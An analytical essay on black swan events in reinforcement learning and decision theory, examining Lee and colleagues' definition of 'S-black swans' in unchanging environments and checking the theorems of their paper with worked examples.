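In a non-stationary process, the transition probabilities or the rewards change over time. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) writes them as *p*ₜ and *r*ₜ for each time *t*. Suppose the sea turns rougher after the captain's thousandth trip, and the chance of damage rises from 1 to 10 per cent. The expected return from the open sea falls from about 90 to about 9, while the bay still offers 60. The captain's old policy of choosing the open sea is now much worse than choosing the bay, but the logbook contains no evidence of the change yet.

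A captain who relies on the logbook, which shows about ten cases of damage in 1,000 trips, will also be slow to notice the higher risk. If the captain keeps fishing in the open sea and gives every trip equal weight, the recorded frequency will pass 4.2 per cent only after about 550 more trips and 55 repairs. A captain who looked at only the last 50 trips would notice much sooner. In calm water, however, there is about a 60 per cent chance that 50 trips will pass without any damage, so that captain would often overlook a real but rare danger. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, describes the general problem as a dilemma between keeping old knowledge and learning from new information.

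Lecarpentier and Rachelson study a planner who knows today's probabilities but not how they will change. If the planner treats this "snapshot" as permanent, its estimates of future rewards will be wrong. Their algorithm assumes a limit on how fast the environment can change and plans for the worst change within that limit. Suppose, for example, that a captain's chance of damage starts at 1 per cent and can rise by at most a tenth of a percentage point a day. The captain would know that the open sea would still be the better choice for a single trip at any time in the next 31 days. A sudden jump to 10 per cent would break that guarantee. The method therefore protects against gradual deterioration, but the events people call black swans are often abrupt. Lecarpentier and Rachelson defend the limit by arguing that unlimited change would be unrealistic and hard to plan for.

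Some changes are caused by the decision-maker. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that earns 8 points a day by walking to its task or 10 by running, but running wears out its motors and reduces the reward from both. Suppose each run cuts all later rewards by 5 per cent. On any day running still earns a quarter more than walking, so a program that attributes the decline to outside causes will keep making the robot run. By the eleventh day the robot will have earned less in total than one that walked every day. Tracking the decline more accurately would not help, because the program would still attribute it to the wrong cause.

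### How machine-learning researchers used the idea

Lee and colleagues cite six papers from 2019 to 2024 as examples of the standard view. Three of them show how differently researchers used the term.

Prestwich (2019), in *Tuning forecasting algorithms for black swans*, studied simple methods for predicting the next value in a series. Analysts normally tune the settings of these methods to past data. Prestwich added invented non-stationary series to that data and called them "black swans" because they represented bad cases absent from the records. Experts had to choose the invented series, and so had to state their assumptions about the future, but any case they did not think of would still be missing.

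*Handling Black Swan Events in Deep Learning with Diversely Extrapolated Neural Networks* (Wabartha, Durand and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for detecting inputs unlike anything in a program's training data. A common technique is to train several neural networks on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. But the networks often agree on unfamiliar inputs too, which makes the estimated uncertainty too low. Wabartha and colleagues therefore trained each network to disagree with a reference network on inputs at the edge of the training data or from other, similar datasets.

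In one test, the researchers gave 50 networks ten points from one part of a curve that had a second peak elsewhere. The networks' predictions spread widely enough to include the unseen peak, while those of most rival methods did not. In another test, networks learned to control a simulated robot arm that reached for a red ball. When the researchers changed the ball to blue, an ordinary group of networks became more confident.

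*Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) uses the theory of online learning, in which an algorithm makes a series of decisions and receives the loss for each one afterwards. *Static regret* is the gap between the algorithm's total loss and that of the best single action, chosen with hindsight. *Dynamic regret* compares the algorithm with a sequence of actions that may change at every step.

The captain's case shows the difference between static and dynamic regret. Leaving aside the days lost to repairs, a trip to the open sea is worth 9 on average in calm water (10 minus a 1 per cent chance of losing 100) and nothing in rough water. Over 1,000 calm trips and 1,000 rough ones, always going to the open sea would earn 9,000. Always staying in the bay would earn 12,000, so the static regret is 3,000. Switching to the bay when the sea turned rough would earn 15,000, so the dynamic regret is 6,000.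 An algorithm can therefore have low static regret and still respond badly to change.

Jin, one of Lee's co-authors, hoped to build algorithms that would gain from shocks, but acknowledged mathematical obstacles. If changes are unpredictable and do not become rare over time, no algorithm can guarantee small dynamic regret. Researchers can avoid this problem by assuming that the environment changes smoothly or follows a pattern, but Jin warned that such assumptions may rule out surprises in advance.

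Later work has done more to improve the tools than to remove these limits. *NS-Gym* (2025) provides what its developers call the first simulation toolkit designed for non-stationary Markov decision processes, which lets researchers compare algorithms on the same problems. The 2026 survey still describes research on continual reinforcement learning as relatively new, and says that no single algorithm is likely to perform well in every environment.

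### Systems that add new possibilities

The captain's sea became more dangerous, but the list of possible states stayed the same, and the captain had always known that boats can be damaged. Barth and Schreft argue that in some systems the list keeps changing. They call these *complex adaptive systems*, which are large networks whose members and links change as they interact, sometimes with feedback that amplifies a small disturbance.

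They argue that when a system is both complex and adaptive, people's knowledge of how it works goes out of date while they are still acquiring it. Quantum mechanics is complex, but its laws stay the same, so physicists could work them out over time. A simple system that adapts is also manageable, because modellers can update their model as the system changes.

Barth and Schreft believe that modern finance fits this description. Firms' exposures to one another change almost continuously, and nobody can know for certain who owes what to whom. Many firms also buy software and computing from the same few suppliers, so they can fail together in new ways. Mistaken beliefs can change the system too. Because the insurer AIG misjudged the risk of a nationwide housing crash, it sold a great deal of protection on mortgage bonds. Those sales created exposures to house prices that would not otherwise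 have existed, which made the eventual crash worse.

Barth and Schreft give good reason to expect new kinds of financial trouble when they say that shocks are more likely to be black swans in complex adaptive systems, but they do not compare how often such events occur in different types of system. They also acknowledge that past crises have much in common, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of ready cash. Whether a crisis counts as new therefore depends partly on how finely one classifies events. The 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank was one of many bank runs, but arguably the first to happen at the speed of online banking.

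### A proof that unimaginable events occur

Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018), in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events*, attempted something more ambitious, a logical proof that black swans must happen. They call an event a black swan if a given observer cannot imagine it, meaning that the observer cannot work out any response to it. They leave out Taleb's third attribute. Their proof rests on two assumptions:

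- *The Horatio principle*: some event occurs that is so large that the observer cannot imagine anything larger.
- *Murphy's law*: for every event that occurs, a larger one also occurs.

The proof starts with the event that the Horatio principle describes. By Murphy's law, something larger also occurs. The observer cannot imagine anything larger, so an unimaginable event occurs.

The logic is valid, but Murphy's law is very hard to accept because it requires an endless series of events, each larger than the one before. It fails for any finite series, however terrible. If a farm only ever suffers a frost, a drought and a fire, nothing larger follows the largest of the three. The support for the Horatio principle is also incomplete. Santoli and Siebenbrunner appeal to Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, but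 they concede that this result does not fully establish their principle.

Their theory also does not include time, so it cannot represent how an unimaginable event becomes familiar. HIV was unimaginable to a blood bank in 1970 and familiar to everyone twenty years later. Most events that people call black swans become familiar in the same way.

Santoli and Siebenbrunner are more convincing when they distinguish unimaginable events from Knightian uncertainty. A captain who knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities can still compare the worst result of each action and choose the least bad. But if an unknown disease could poison all the fish in the bay, that comparison would leave out the true worst case. Santoli and Siebenbrunner conclude that no computational model of decision-making can take every event into account. The captain can still save for "something I haven't thought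 of", but cannot calculate how much will be enough.

### Making room for a new possibility

After a surprise, a decision-maker has to fit the new possibility in among the old ones. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot do this, because it only redistributes belief among possibilities already on the list. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule known as *reverse Bayesianism*. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it, for any two events *E* and *F* that the person already knew about,

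π₁(*E*) / π₁(*F*) = π₀(*E*) / π₀(*F*),

where π₀ is the person's belief before becoming aware of the new possibility and π₁ the belief afterwards. The old possibilities give up some probability to the new one but keep their proportions.

Suppose the gambler stung by a wasp had been drawing from an urn of 30 red balls and 60 yellow ones, and so gave red a probability of one third and yellow two thirds. If the gambler now puts the chance of another sting at 10 per cent, the rule lowers red to 30 per cent and yellow to 60 per cent, keeping yellow twice as likely as red. The number the gambler most needs is the chance of another sting, and the rule gives no way to work it out.

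Keeping the proportions is not always sensible either. *Unforeseen Evidence* points out that becoming aware of a possibility can itself provide information. Suppose a householder who has considered only fire and burglary, and thinks burglary twice as likely, learns that the gas main under the street leaks. The householder now considers an explosion possible, but fire also becomes more likely relative to burglary. A later version of the rule requires fixed proportions only among some of the old events.

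*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) objects to using the rule in strategic settings because other people may also choose which possibilities to mention. A salesman who describes an obscure danger to a customer has reasons for picking that danger, and a sensible customer would take them into account.

The 2013 rule applies only after someone has discovered the new possibility. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), Karni and Vierø extended their approach in 2017 to people who know that their list of possibilities may be incomplete, and Vierø developed it further in 2021 and 2023. Such people can reserve some probability for "something else". This guards against false certainty but gives little guidance on how much to spend on protection, because the potential loss is unknown.

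### Is the changing-world view standard?

The view is common in machine learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that standard Markov decision processes assume fixed transition and reward functions, so when a trained program fails in use, a change in conditions is an obvious possible cause. Prestwich's invented series are explicitly non-stationary, and Jin defines the whole problem in terms of change.

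Lee and colleagues' description does not fully fit even the papers they cite. The curve in Wabartha and colleagues' first test never changed. The networks had seen only part of it, much as a gambler may never have drawn the black ball. The change from a red target to a blue one is closer to Lee and colleagues' description. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) lists two goals under the heading "Black Swans": adapting to evolving environments and enduring once-in-a-century events. Once-in-a-century events can occur even if the environment does not change, as with a flood that has a fixed 1 per cent chance each year.

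The description fits less well outside machine learning. Taleb's own account rests largely on the observer's limited knowledge, and neither fat tails nor Aven's three types require the environment to change. Lee and colleagues' more careful claim, that the belief prevails in "most algorithmic approaches", is easier to defend than the claim that it is the standard view of black swans in general. Because Taleb already focuses on what the observer doesn't know, their emphasis on misjudgement departs from his account less than they suggest.

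### Stationary under which description?

A modeller can turn a changing process into a stationary one by adding the date to the state, so the changing-world view's distinction between changing and unchanging environments also depends on how the states are defined. The captain's model, for example, could replace the state "seaworthy" with "seaworthy on day 1", "seaworthy on day 2" and so on. The chance of damage would be 1 per cent in some of these states and 10 per cent in others, and each state's chance would stay fixed. The butcher, who knew the date, saw the turkey's world this way.

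Lecarpentier and Rachelson point out that adding the date makes the process stationary on paper, but they also note a practical drawback. A program that can replay a simulation many times can learn what happens on every date, but someone who lives through the days once sees each date only once and has no data about the dates still to come. Chandak and colleagues make the same point about health care, where nobody can go back and sample past years again. Adding the date doesn't make any event easier to foresee.

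A hidden variable can be more useful. Suppose the sea switches between a calm regime and a rough one with a fixed probability. The whole system, including the regime, is then stationary. The captain cannot see the regime and has to infer it, which makes the problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process.

In this model, each case of damage multiplies the odds that the sea is rough by ten, because damage is ten times as likely in rough water. Each safe trip reduces the odds by about 9 per cent. A captain who starts by giving the rough regime a 1 in 1,000 chance will typically reach even odds after about 50 rough trips, compared with the 550 needed with the averaged logbook. The captain has this advantage because they had the right two regimes in mind beforehand. Jin notes that methods of this kind can handle any number of switches between a limited set of hidden states, but fall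 short when new states keep appearing.

Khetarpal and colleagues treat the two descriptions as complementary views of the same problem, which can be modelled either with rules that change or with fixed rules and a partly hidden state. Powell claims in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020) that any properly modelled sequential decision problem is Markovian, so if the past still matters, the modeller has left something out of the state. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets the environment depend on the entire history, which also covers any change that depends on the date.

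*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) notes that an environment may also appear to change because a program has an imperfect view of the state, even though the underlying physics stays the same. Similarly, if a ship's depth gauge slips, familiar readings no longer mean safe water, although the seabed has not moved.

Sometimes the full state of the world is too large for the decision-maker, or agent, to hold. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) starts from the idea that the world looks non-stationary to any agent with limited capacity. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise this idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* by treating the agent as a program running inside its environment. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white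 cells that all follow one fixed, non-random rule. A program inside the grid can see and store only a small part of it, and Lewandowski and colleagues show that the program therefore faces a partially observable process, however large the program is. They also conclude that it does worse if it ever stops learning, but this depends on the goal they give it, which rewards behaviour that is complex but still predictable from past experience.

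The modeller chooses the list of states. Once that list is fixed, whether the probabilities change is a question of fact. If the state may include the date, every black swan occurs in a stationary environment, and Lee and colleagues' hypothesis is trivially true. Their rule for classifying black swans has a similar weakness, since any changing process counts as stationary over a short enough interval. The hypothesis is substantive only if the states are fixed in advance, in terms the decision-maker could have used, and their probabilities still do not change.

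## A formal definition for an unchanging world

Lee and colleagues hold the states and probabilities fixed and attribute the error to the person choosing. They hypothesize that black swans can originate from "misperceptions of an event's reward and likelihood", even in a static environment. Because they claim only that this can happen, one clear case would establish the hypothesis, though it wouldn't show how often this happens.

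They call such an event an *S-black swan*. In an earlier abstract, Lee and colleagues called it a "spatial" black swan, which is probably where the S comes from. Informally, it is a combination of a state and an action that a person treats as impossible although it occasionally occurs, and whose reward the person overestimates. (One sentence in the paper's introduction says that the true reward is higher than the perceived one, but the formal definition requires it to be lower.)

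The paper's title refers to human irrationality, by which Lee and colleagues mean rational behaviour based on a false belief about the world.

### Three models of one environment

The definition rests on three Markov decision processes, all of them stationary:

- The *true environment* contains the actual transition probabilities and rewards. Lee and colleagues call it the ground MDP.
- The *perceived model* has the same states and actions, but with distorted rewards and probabilities. They call it the Human MDP.
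- The *estimated model* is what the person works out from a record of perceived events. They call it the Human-Estimation MDP.

Two gamblers drawing from the urn with 999 white balls and one black one show why the perceived and estimated models are separate. One sees every ball correctly but stops after 500 draws without drawing the black ball, so the estimate is wrong only because the sample was too small. The other plays in poor light and mistakes the black ball for a white one whenever it comes up, so this gambler's record will show only white balls no matter how long the game lasts.

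Lee and colleagues call the difference between the true environment and the perceived model the *perception gap*, and the difference between the perceived and estimated models the *estimation gap*. They describe misperception as information lost while a person turns observations into the summary used for choosing. This description requires a boundary between the person and the world. For example, a captain who correctly reads a faulty depth gauge misperceives the sea if the gauge counts as part of the captain's perception, but not if it counts as part of the ship.

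### How the rewards are distorted

The function *u* turns each true reward into a perceived one and has the general shape of prospect theory's value function. Its loss branch, *u*⁻, never decreases as the reward rises, has a slope greater than 1 just below zero, and flattens as losses grow. Small losses therefore seem larger than they are, but a large enough loss can seem smaller than it is.

With Tversky and Kahneman's figures, a loss seems milder than it is only when it exceeds about 861 units, and milder by more than 500 units only when it exceeds about 3,330. These thresholds depend on the unit. The lower one is $861 if losses are measured in dollars, but $8.61 if the same losses are measured in cents. Anyone who uses this curve to find S-black swans therefore has to justify the scale on which they compare true and perceived losses.

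### How the probabilities are distorted

The function *w* turns true probabilities into perceived ones. The version for losses, *w*⁻, starts at zero and rises slowly, so small probabilities get too little weight. It then steepens until the weight equals the true probability at some point *b*.

This is the opposite of the curve Tversky and Kahneman fitted, which gave small probabilities extra weight. It is closer to the choices of people who learn about a loss from experience. Lee and colleagues require the slope of *w*⁻ to be "increasing" below *b*. They must mean the slope never decreases, which allows the curve to be completely flat at the start. Otherwise every positive probability would get some weight and no event could meet their definition.

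They apply *w* to how often the person visits each pair of state and action, rather than to each transition from one state to the next. For a policy π, the *visitation probability* of a pair is

*P*^π(*s*, *a*) = [(1 − γ)/(1 − γ^*T*)] × the sum of γ^*t* × Pr(*s*ₜ = *s* and *a*ₜ = *a*),

where *t* runs from 0 to *T* − 1, *T* is the number of steps and γ is the discount factor. The fraction in front makes the probabilities of all the pairs add up to 1. (The published formula has it upside down.)

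The fishing captain's boat has a 1 per cent chance of damage on each trip to the open sea. If the captain always goes there when the boat is seaworthy, and γ is 0.9, the pair "damaged, repair" has a visitation probability of about 0.89 per cent over a long horizon. If the captain always fishes in the bay, the probability is zero. An event can therefore be an S-black swan under one policy and not under another, even for the same person.

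Visitation probabilities make a whole policy look like a single gamble. The captain's average reward is 0.9911 × 10 − 0.0089 × 100, or about 9.02 a day. Multiplying this by 10, the total of the discount weights, gives the expected return of about 90. To get the perceived return, Lee and colleagues replace each reward with *u* of that reward and each probability with its weight under *w*, as prospect theory does for a gamble.

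They give two other reasons. Their basic unit for an event is a pair of state and action, and they argue that distorting a transition probability amounts to distorting the state itself. To connect this with data, they prove a lemma that represents the distortion as a function *h* that replaces one state with another. The person then records *h*(*s*) instead of *s*, as the gambler in poor light writes "white" for black. The proof assumes that rewards take every value between the worst and the best. If there are only a few states, none may have the required probability.

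### The two conditions

Definition 4 in the paper covers environments with separate, countable states and actions. It uses a margin *C*, which must be well above zero, and a small positive threshold ε. A state-action pair (*s*, *a*) is an S-black swan if it meets two conditions.

**High risk.** The person perceives the loss as milder than it is by more than the margin:

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *u*⁻(*R*(*s*, *a*)) < −*C*

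**Rare.** The pair has a small positive probability but adds nothing to the perceived total. To check this, rank all the pairs from the least visited to the most visited. If (*s*, *a*) is number *k* in the ranking, then

*w*⁻(*P*₁ + … + *P*ₖ) = *w*⁻(*P*₁ + … + *P*ₖ₋₁), while 0 < *P*ₖ < ε.

The left side is the weight of everything up to and including the pair, and the right side is the weight of everything before it. If they are equal, the person treats the pair as impossible.

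The high-risk condition measures the error in a person's estimate of the loss, not the loss itself. The true loss must still exceed *C*, because a perceived loss cannot be less than zero. But the condition excludes even an enormous catastrophe if the person has judged its severity correctly. Lee and colleagues do not say how to choose *C* and ε, so two analysts who agree on every fact can still classify an event differently.

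### A worked example

Suppose the captain's engine can catch fire at sea. A fire costs 1,000, but the captain counts only the price of a new engine and estimates the loss at 400. The fire's visitation probability is 0.001, and the captain gives no weight to any total probability below 0.002. The margin *C* is 500 and ε is 0.002. No other event on the captain's list is as rare as a fire.

The fire meets the high-risk condition because −1,000 − (−400) = −600, which is below −500. It also meets the rarity condition because the running totals before and after the fire, 0 and 0.001, both get a weight of zero, and 0.001 lies between 0 and ε.

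An insurer now offers to cover the full loss for 0.5 a day.

| | True environment | Perceived model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a fire | 1,000 | 400 |
| Probability or weight | 0.001 | 0 |
| Expected loss per day | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of cover per day | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Better choice | Buy | Refuse |

The captain refuses, and would refuse at any price above zero. Ignoring discounting, 1,000 days of cover would cost 500 and save 1,000 on average. There is a 63 per cent chance of at least one fire in that time.

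Correcting only one of the two mistakes would not change the decision. A captain who learned that a fire costs 1,000, but still gave it no weight, would still see an expected loss of zero. One who learned the true probability, but still put the loss at 400, would expect to lose 0.4 a day and refuse to pay 0.5 for cover. If the cover cost 0.3, correcting the probability alone would change the decision.

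As long as the weight is zero, the perceived size of the loss doesn't affect the choice, but it does affect whether the event counts as an S-black swan. A second captain who knows that a fire would cost 1,000, but gives it no weight, refuses the same cover and suffers the same fire, yet for this captain the fire is not an S-black swan. In the slides *A Hypothesis on Black Swan in Unchanging Environments*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) call a person's perception "safe" if no event meets both conditions. By that standard, the second captain's perception could be safe even though this captain would refuse fire cover at any price.

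The running totals also matter when there are several rare events. Suppose three accidents each have a probability of 0.0009, and the weight is again zero below 0.002. The totals are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.0027. The first two accidents get no weight, but the third gets some because it takes the total past 0.002. Since all three are equally likely, their order is arbitrary, and the definition does not determine which one gets the weight.

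### Losses on a continuous scale

Definition 5 covers cases in which losses can take any value, such as storm damage. It assumes that every pair of state and action has its own reward, so that the reward alone identifies the event. The high-risk condition stays the same. The rarity condition becomes

[the slope of *w*⁻ at *F*(*R*)] × *P*(*R*) = 0, while 0 < *P*(*R*) < ε.

Here *F*(*R*) is the probability of a reward as bad as *R* or worse, and *P*(*R*) is the probability of *R* itself, or its probability density if rewards are continuous. Because *P*(*R*) is positive, the slope must be zero, so a slightly higher chance of such a loss would not change its weight. Like cumulative prospect theory, this version ranks events by severity instead of rarity, so equally likely accidents of different sizes have a definite order.

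The harm from ignoring the worst losses depends on how fat the tail is. Suppose the person gives no weight to the worst 0.2 per cent of losses. If losses follow a power law from the smallest upwards, with tail exponent α above 1, those cases account for 0.002^(1 − 1/α) of the total expected loss. That is about 4.5 per cent when α is 2, and about 44 per cent when α is 1.15. A fat tail makes the same misperception much more harmful, though it does not create an S-black swan.

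### Distorted perception or too little data?

People in the experiments on rare events often stopped sampling too soon, which produces what Lee and colleagues call an estimation gap. Definition 4 concerns only the perception gap, so on a strict reading it excludes the best-documented reason people are surprised in an unchanging world.

Lee and colleagues depart from this strict reading when they argue for their hypothesis. They write that people misjudge rare events partly because such events provide too little data, and give the example of someone in a dangerous job who has never seen an accident. In their slides, they advise designers of machine-learning systems to overestimate the likelihood of high-risk events that have zero probability in the training data, but an event's absence from the data is a sampling problem regardless of how anyone perceives the event.

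A looser reading would count as a black swan any real possibility that is given no weight, whether because of perception or a small sample. The hypothesis then has much better experimental support. But the two causes need different remedies, because more data can correct a small sample but not a record that systematically leaves something out.

### Black swans at every step

Lee and colleagues first describe black swans in general as rare, high-risk occurrences that differ significantly from what prior experience led people to expect, such as an unexpected transition or an abnormal reward. In Definition 3, they identify each event by its state, action and time step. Under their classification rule, an event is an S-black swan if the same state and action would be a black swan at every time step in the period. They attribute such events to the environment's stationarity.

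According to Proposition 1, every black swan meets this rule over some interval. Lee and colleagues do not prove this, but the proof is easy. An interval that contains only the moment of the event is enough, because the event is a black swan at that moment and therefore at every moment in the interval.

They illustrate the proposition with three kinds of environment. If the environment changes at every step, only the single-step interval is certain to work. If it stays constant for a while and then changes, the whole constant block works. If it never changes, every interval works. Suppose the captain's sea is calm for 1,000 days and rough for the next 1,000, and damage is a black swan only in rough water. The damage passes the test for days 1,001 to 2,000 but fails it for days 1 to 2,000.

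Proposition 1 therefore removes any absolute distinction between black swans from changing and unchanging worlds. The turkey's death, for example, counts as stationary in origin if the interval is the Wednesday before Thanksgiving. Someone who chooses the interval after the event can always get the classification they want.

The distinction is still useful if the interval is fixed beforehand, for instance as the period that produced the person's evidence plus the period they are planning for. If a captain's logbook covers 1,000 calm days and the boat is damaged on the first rough one, the captain was relying on evidence from different conditions. A change in the sea does not explain the damage if the captain had ignored the same risk since the first day. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, criticise static safety tests for overlooking that environments evolve, so two of the hypothesis's four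 authors evidently see it as adding to the changing-world view, not replacing it.

The rule also depends on whether the person's perception changes, not just the environment. If the chance of an engine fire rises from 0.0005 to 0.001 and the captain ignores the risk at both levels, a fire can be a black swan on every day even though the environment has changed. Conversely, if the risk is constant but the captain starts taking fires seriously after the first one, a fire is no longer a black swan on later days, so the first fire does not count as an S-black swan. Lee and colleagues' claim that every black swan in a stationary environment is an S-black swan therefore holds only if the person's perception is stationary too.

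### What remains of Taleb's concept

Lee and colleagues keep Taleb's requirement of a serious impact and his view that the observer's error makes the event a black swan. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb says that Black Swans arise at the "Platonic fold", the place where tidy models meet messy reality and the gap between what people know and what they think they know becomes dangerous. The perception gap is a more exact, numerical version of this idea.

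Lee and colleagues drop Taleb's third attribute, the explanations people invent afterwards, so an engine fire that nobody ever discusses can be an S-black swan. They also drop good surprises, which Taleb calls "serendipitous" Black Swans. Definition 4 uses only the curves for losses. The curve for gains could not easily replace them, because they assume that *w* is steepest near zero for gains, which means a small chance of the best prize always gets at least its true weight. Somebody with that curve could never treat a successful invention as impossible if it was the best outcome on their list.

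The formal definition does not capture another of Taleb's ideas, that an event can happen *because* nobody expects it. He argues that if the attacks of 11 September 2001 had seemed reasonably conceivable the day before, aircraft would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attacks would not have taken place. A stationary model can include locking the doors as an action and attackers who respond to locked doors, but it can include attackers who respond to their victims' beliefs only if the modeller makes those beliefs part of the state.

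The S-black swan, one of Aven's three types, matches the dismissed event but is broader, because it does not require anyone to underestimate the harm. Haugen and Vinnem reserve the term "black swan" for unknown unknowns, so they would not apply it to the engine fire, since the captain knows that engines can burn.

Events that a person has never thought of fit the definition badly. Lee and colleagues assume that the perceived model contains every real state. If a person has missed a state, Lee and colleagues add it to the perceived model with no chance of being reached, so that it does not affect any decision. But they also give it its true reward. The event then fails the high-risk condition, because its loss does not look milder than it is.

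One of Lee and colleagues' supporting cases raises this difficulty. On 4 May 1961, Victor Prather came down in the ocean after a high-altitude balloon flight to test a space suit. He opened his faceplate for fresh air, slipped into the water while attaching himself to a rescue line, and drowned when his suit filled. Lee and colleagues say the planners underestimated the risk of an open faceplate, which suggests a dismissed event, but they also call it an overlooked detail. If nobody had thought about the faceplate, the planners had no perceived loss to compare with the real one.

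The definition's largest addition to Taleb's account is a true probability. Both conditions compare what a person perceives with what is really there, so only someone who knows the true environment can apply them. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* describes a thought experiment in which one person knows exactly how a series of numbers is generated, while an observer behind a veil sees only the numbers and has to infer the probabilities. Taleb thinks everyone who deals with economic risk is behind the veil. In his statement to the House committee, he said that even with the right model, an error too small to detect could make an extreme event look almost a trillion times less likely than it is.

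In a laboratory or a computer simulation, the designer sets the probabilities and can check the definition directly, but for a real boat, somebody has to estimate the 0.001 chance of a fire. If the true chance were zero, the captain would be right to refuse the cover, and even 1,000 days without a fire would not show which figure is correct.

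## What the theorems about misperception prove

Lee and colleagues support their hypothesis with five theorems. The first three concern whether someone who misperceives odds or payoffs will choose a different policy from someone who sees them correctly. The fourth concerns how far the perceived expected return is from the true one, and the fifth concerns how long a person is likely to wait for an S-black swan. Theorems 1 and 3 hold, with small qualifications. Theorem 2 is false as stated, the proof of Theorem 4 does not establish its formula, and the inequality in Theorem 5 is reversed. The main idea behind Theorem 4, that more data cannot correct a distorted perception, still holds.

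### One step without chance

Theorem 1 covers a person who makes one decision and collects one reward. In the model, that reward depends only on the current state and the action, so chance plays no part. The function *u*, which turns true rewards into perceived ones, never ranks a smaller reward above a larger one. With Tversky and Kahneman's figures, for example, a captain who could earn 6 in the bay or 10 in the open sea would perceive about 4.8 and 7.6, and would still prefer the open sea. (If *u* is flat for very large losses, two unequal losses can look equal, and the person may pick the worse one.)

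Lee and colleagues suggest that a short horizon may therefore reduce the influence of human irrationality. But the theorem covers only decisions without risk, and short decisions can involve risk. A gambler who bets once on a ball from an urn makes a single decision, and misjudging the odds can easily spoil it.

They illustrate it with the insurance example, in which a person can pay 15 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000. They point out that the person still ranks losing 1,000 below losing 15, and losing 15 below losing nothing. But the decision to pay also depends on how much weight the person gives to the 1 per cent chance.

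### A counterexample with two states

A small example contradicts Theorem 2's claim that misperception also leaves the best policy unchanged over any number of steps if the environment has only two states.

Suppose a boat is either sound or wrecked, and the captain plans for two days. When the boat is sound, the captain can pay 5 for protection, which guarantees it will be sound the next day. Without protection, the boat has a 1 per cent chance of being wrecked the next day. Each day with a wrecked boat costs 1,000. Protection is pointless on the second day because the plan ends there.

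| Choice on the first day | True expected cost | Perceived cost if the 1% gets no weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for protection | 5 | 5 |
| Do without | 10 | 0 |
| Better choice | Pay | Do without |

The costs and probabilities are the same on both days, so the environment is stationary. The captain's choice can reverse even if the captain still gives the danger some weight. If the captain perceives the costs correctly, any weight below 0.5 per cent is low enough. With Tversky and Kahneman's value function, the cost of 5 feels like 9.3 and the cost of 1,000 like 982, so any weight below about 0.94 per cent reverses the choice.

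The proof makes an error when it compares two actions. The comparison should add the difference in their immediate rewards to the difference in later rewards. Lee and colleagues write down both parts but then drop the first, on the grounds that all rewards before the last step are zero. They cite a section for this assumption, but its number appears as two question marks, and the paper doesn't state the assumption anywhere else. The assumption would also conflict with a stationary environment, where rewards that are zero before the last step are also zero at the last step.

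Even if rewards came only at the end, the theorem would need a qualification. The captain would then want only the best chance of ending in the better state. The function *w*, which distorts probabilities, never reverses the order of two chances, but it can make them look equal. A captain who gives no weight to either a 0.1 or a 0.05 per cent chance of a wreck may pick the more dangerous route. An S-black swan requires *w* to have exactly this kind of flat stretch.

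The failure of Theorem 2 helps the hypothesis, because it means misperception can lead to a bad choice in an even simpler world than Lee and colleagues thought.

### Three states

Theorem 3 shows that distorted probabilities lead to the wrong policy in some environment with three states and two steps, even when rewards are perceived correctly. The boat example proves this with one change. A captain who chooses protection now spends the second day in a third state, "sound but in debt", which costs 5, instead of paying 5 on the first day. The third state is there only to record the cost that the proof of Theorem 2 left out.

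Lee and colleagues prove the theorem by contradiction. If the distorted and undistorted choices agreed for all possible rewards, differences between decision weights would have to be proportional to differences between probabilities, which is true only if *w* is undistorted.

Theorem 3 also applies to people who exaggerate rare losses. Someone who treats a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 as a 4 per cent chance expects to lose 40, and would pay 20 to avoid a true expected loss of 10. This person wastes money but does not risk an unpleasant surprise. The theorem therefore shows that misperception can cause mistakes, but these mistakes need not be black swans.

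Lee and colleagues also conclude from the first three theorems that the discrepancy between the perceived and true best policies grows with the number of states and the length of the horizon. None of these theorems measures the size of a discrepancy. A lemma in the appendix comes closer, but it only limits how fast errors can accumulate and does not show that they do. For example, if a person's errors in the transition probabilities add up to at most 0.01 for every state and action, the errors in where the person expects to be after ten steps add up to at most 0.1.

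### What more data cannot correct

Theorem 4, which Lee and colleagues call their main finding, shows that the expected return in the estimated model approaches the one in the perceived model as the record grows. It also shows that a gap remains between the perceived model and the true environment, however long the record is. With more data, the gambler in poor light can estimate more precisely how often a ball *looks* black, but not how often it is black.

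The first part uses a standard inequality on how far observed frequencies can stray from the underlying ones. About 26,500 independent observations are enough to be 99 per cent sure that no cumulative frequency is off by more than one percentage point. A captain's observations are not fully independent, because the state of the boat today affects its state tomorrow. An error of one percentage point is also ten times the 0.001 daily chance of an engine fire in the earlier example.

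In the second part, the gap is at least of the order of

[(*R*max − *R*bs) × ε_min − *R*bs × ε] × (*R*max − *R*bs) × *C* / *R*max².

Here *R*max is the largest possible loss, and *R*bs is the loss beyond which the person underestimates by more than the margin *C*. The smallest probability of any S-black swan is ε_min, and ε is the threshold below which an event counts as rare.

The expression in square brackets can be negative, in which case we learn nothing from the formula, because a gap is never smaller than zero. Suppose the largest loss is 1,000 and ε_min is half of ε. The expression is positive only if *R*bs is below 333, so the person must badly underestimate every loss in the top two thirds of the range. If ε_min is a tenth of ε, *R*bs must be below 91. Lee and colleagues mention "specific conditions" on these quantities but don't state them.

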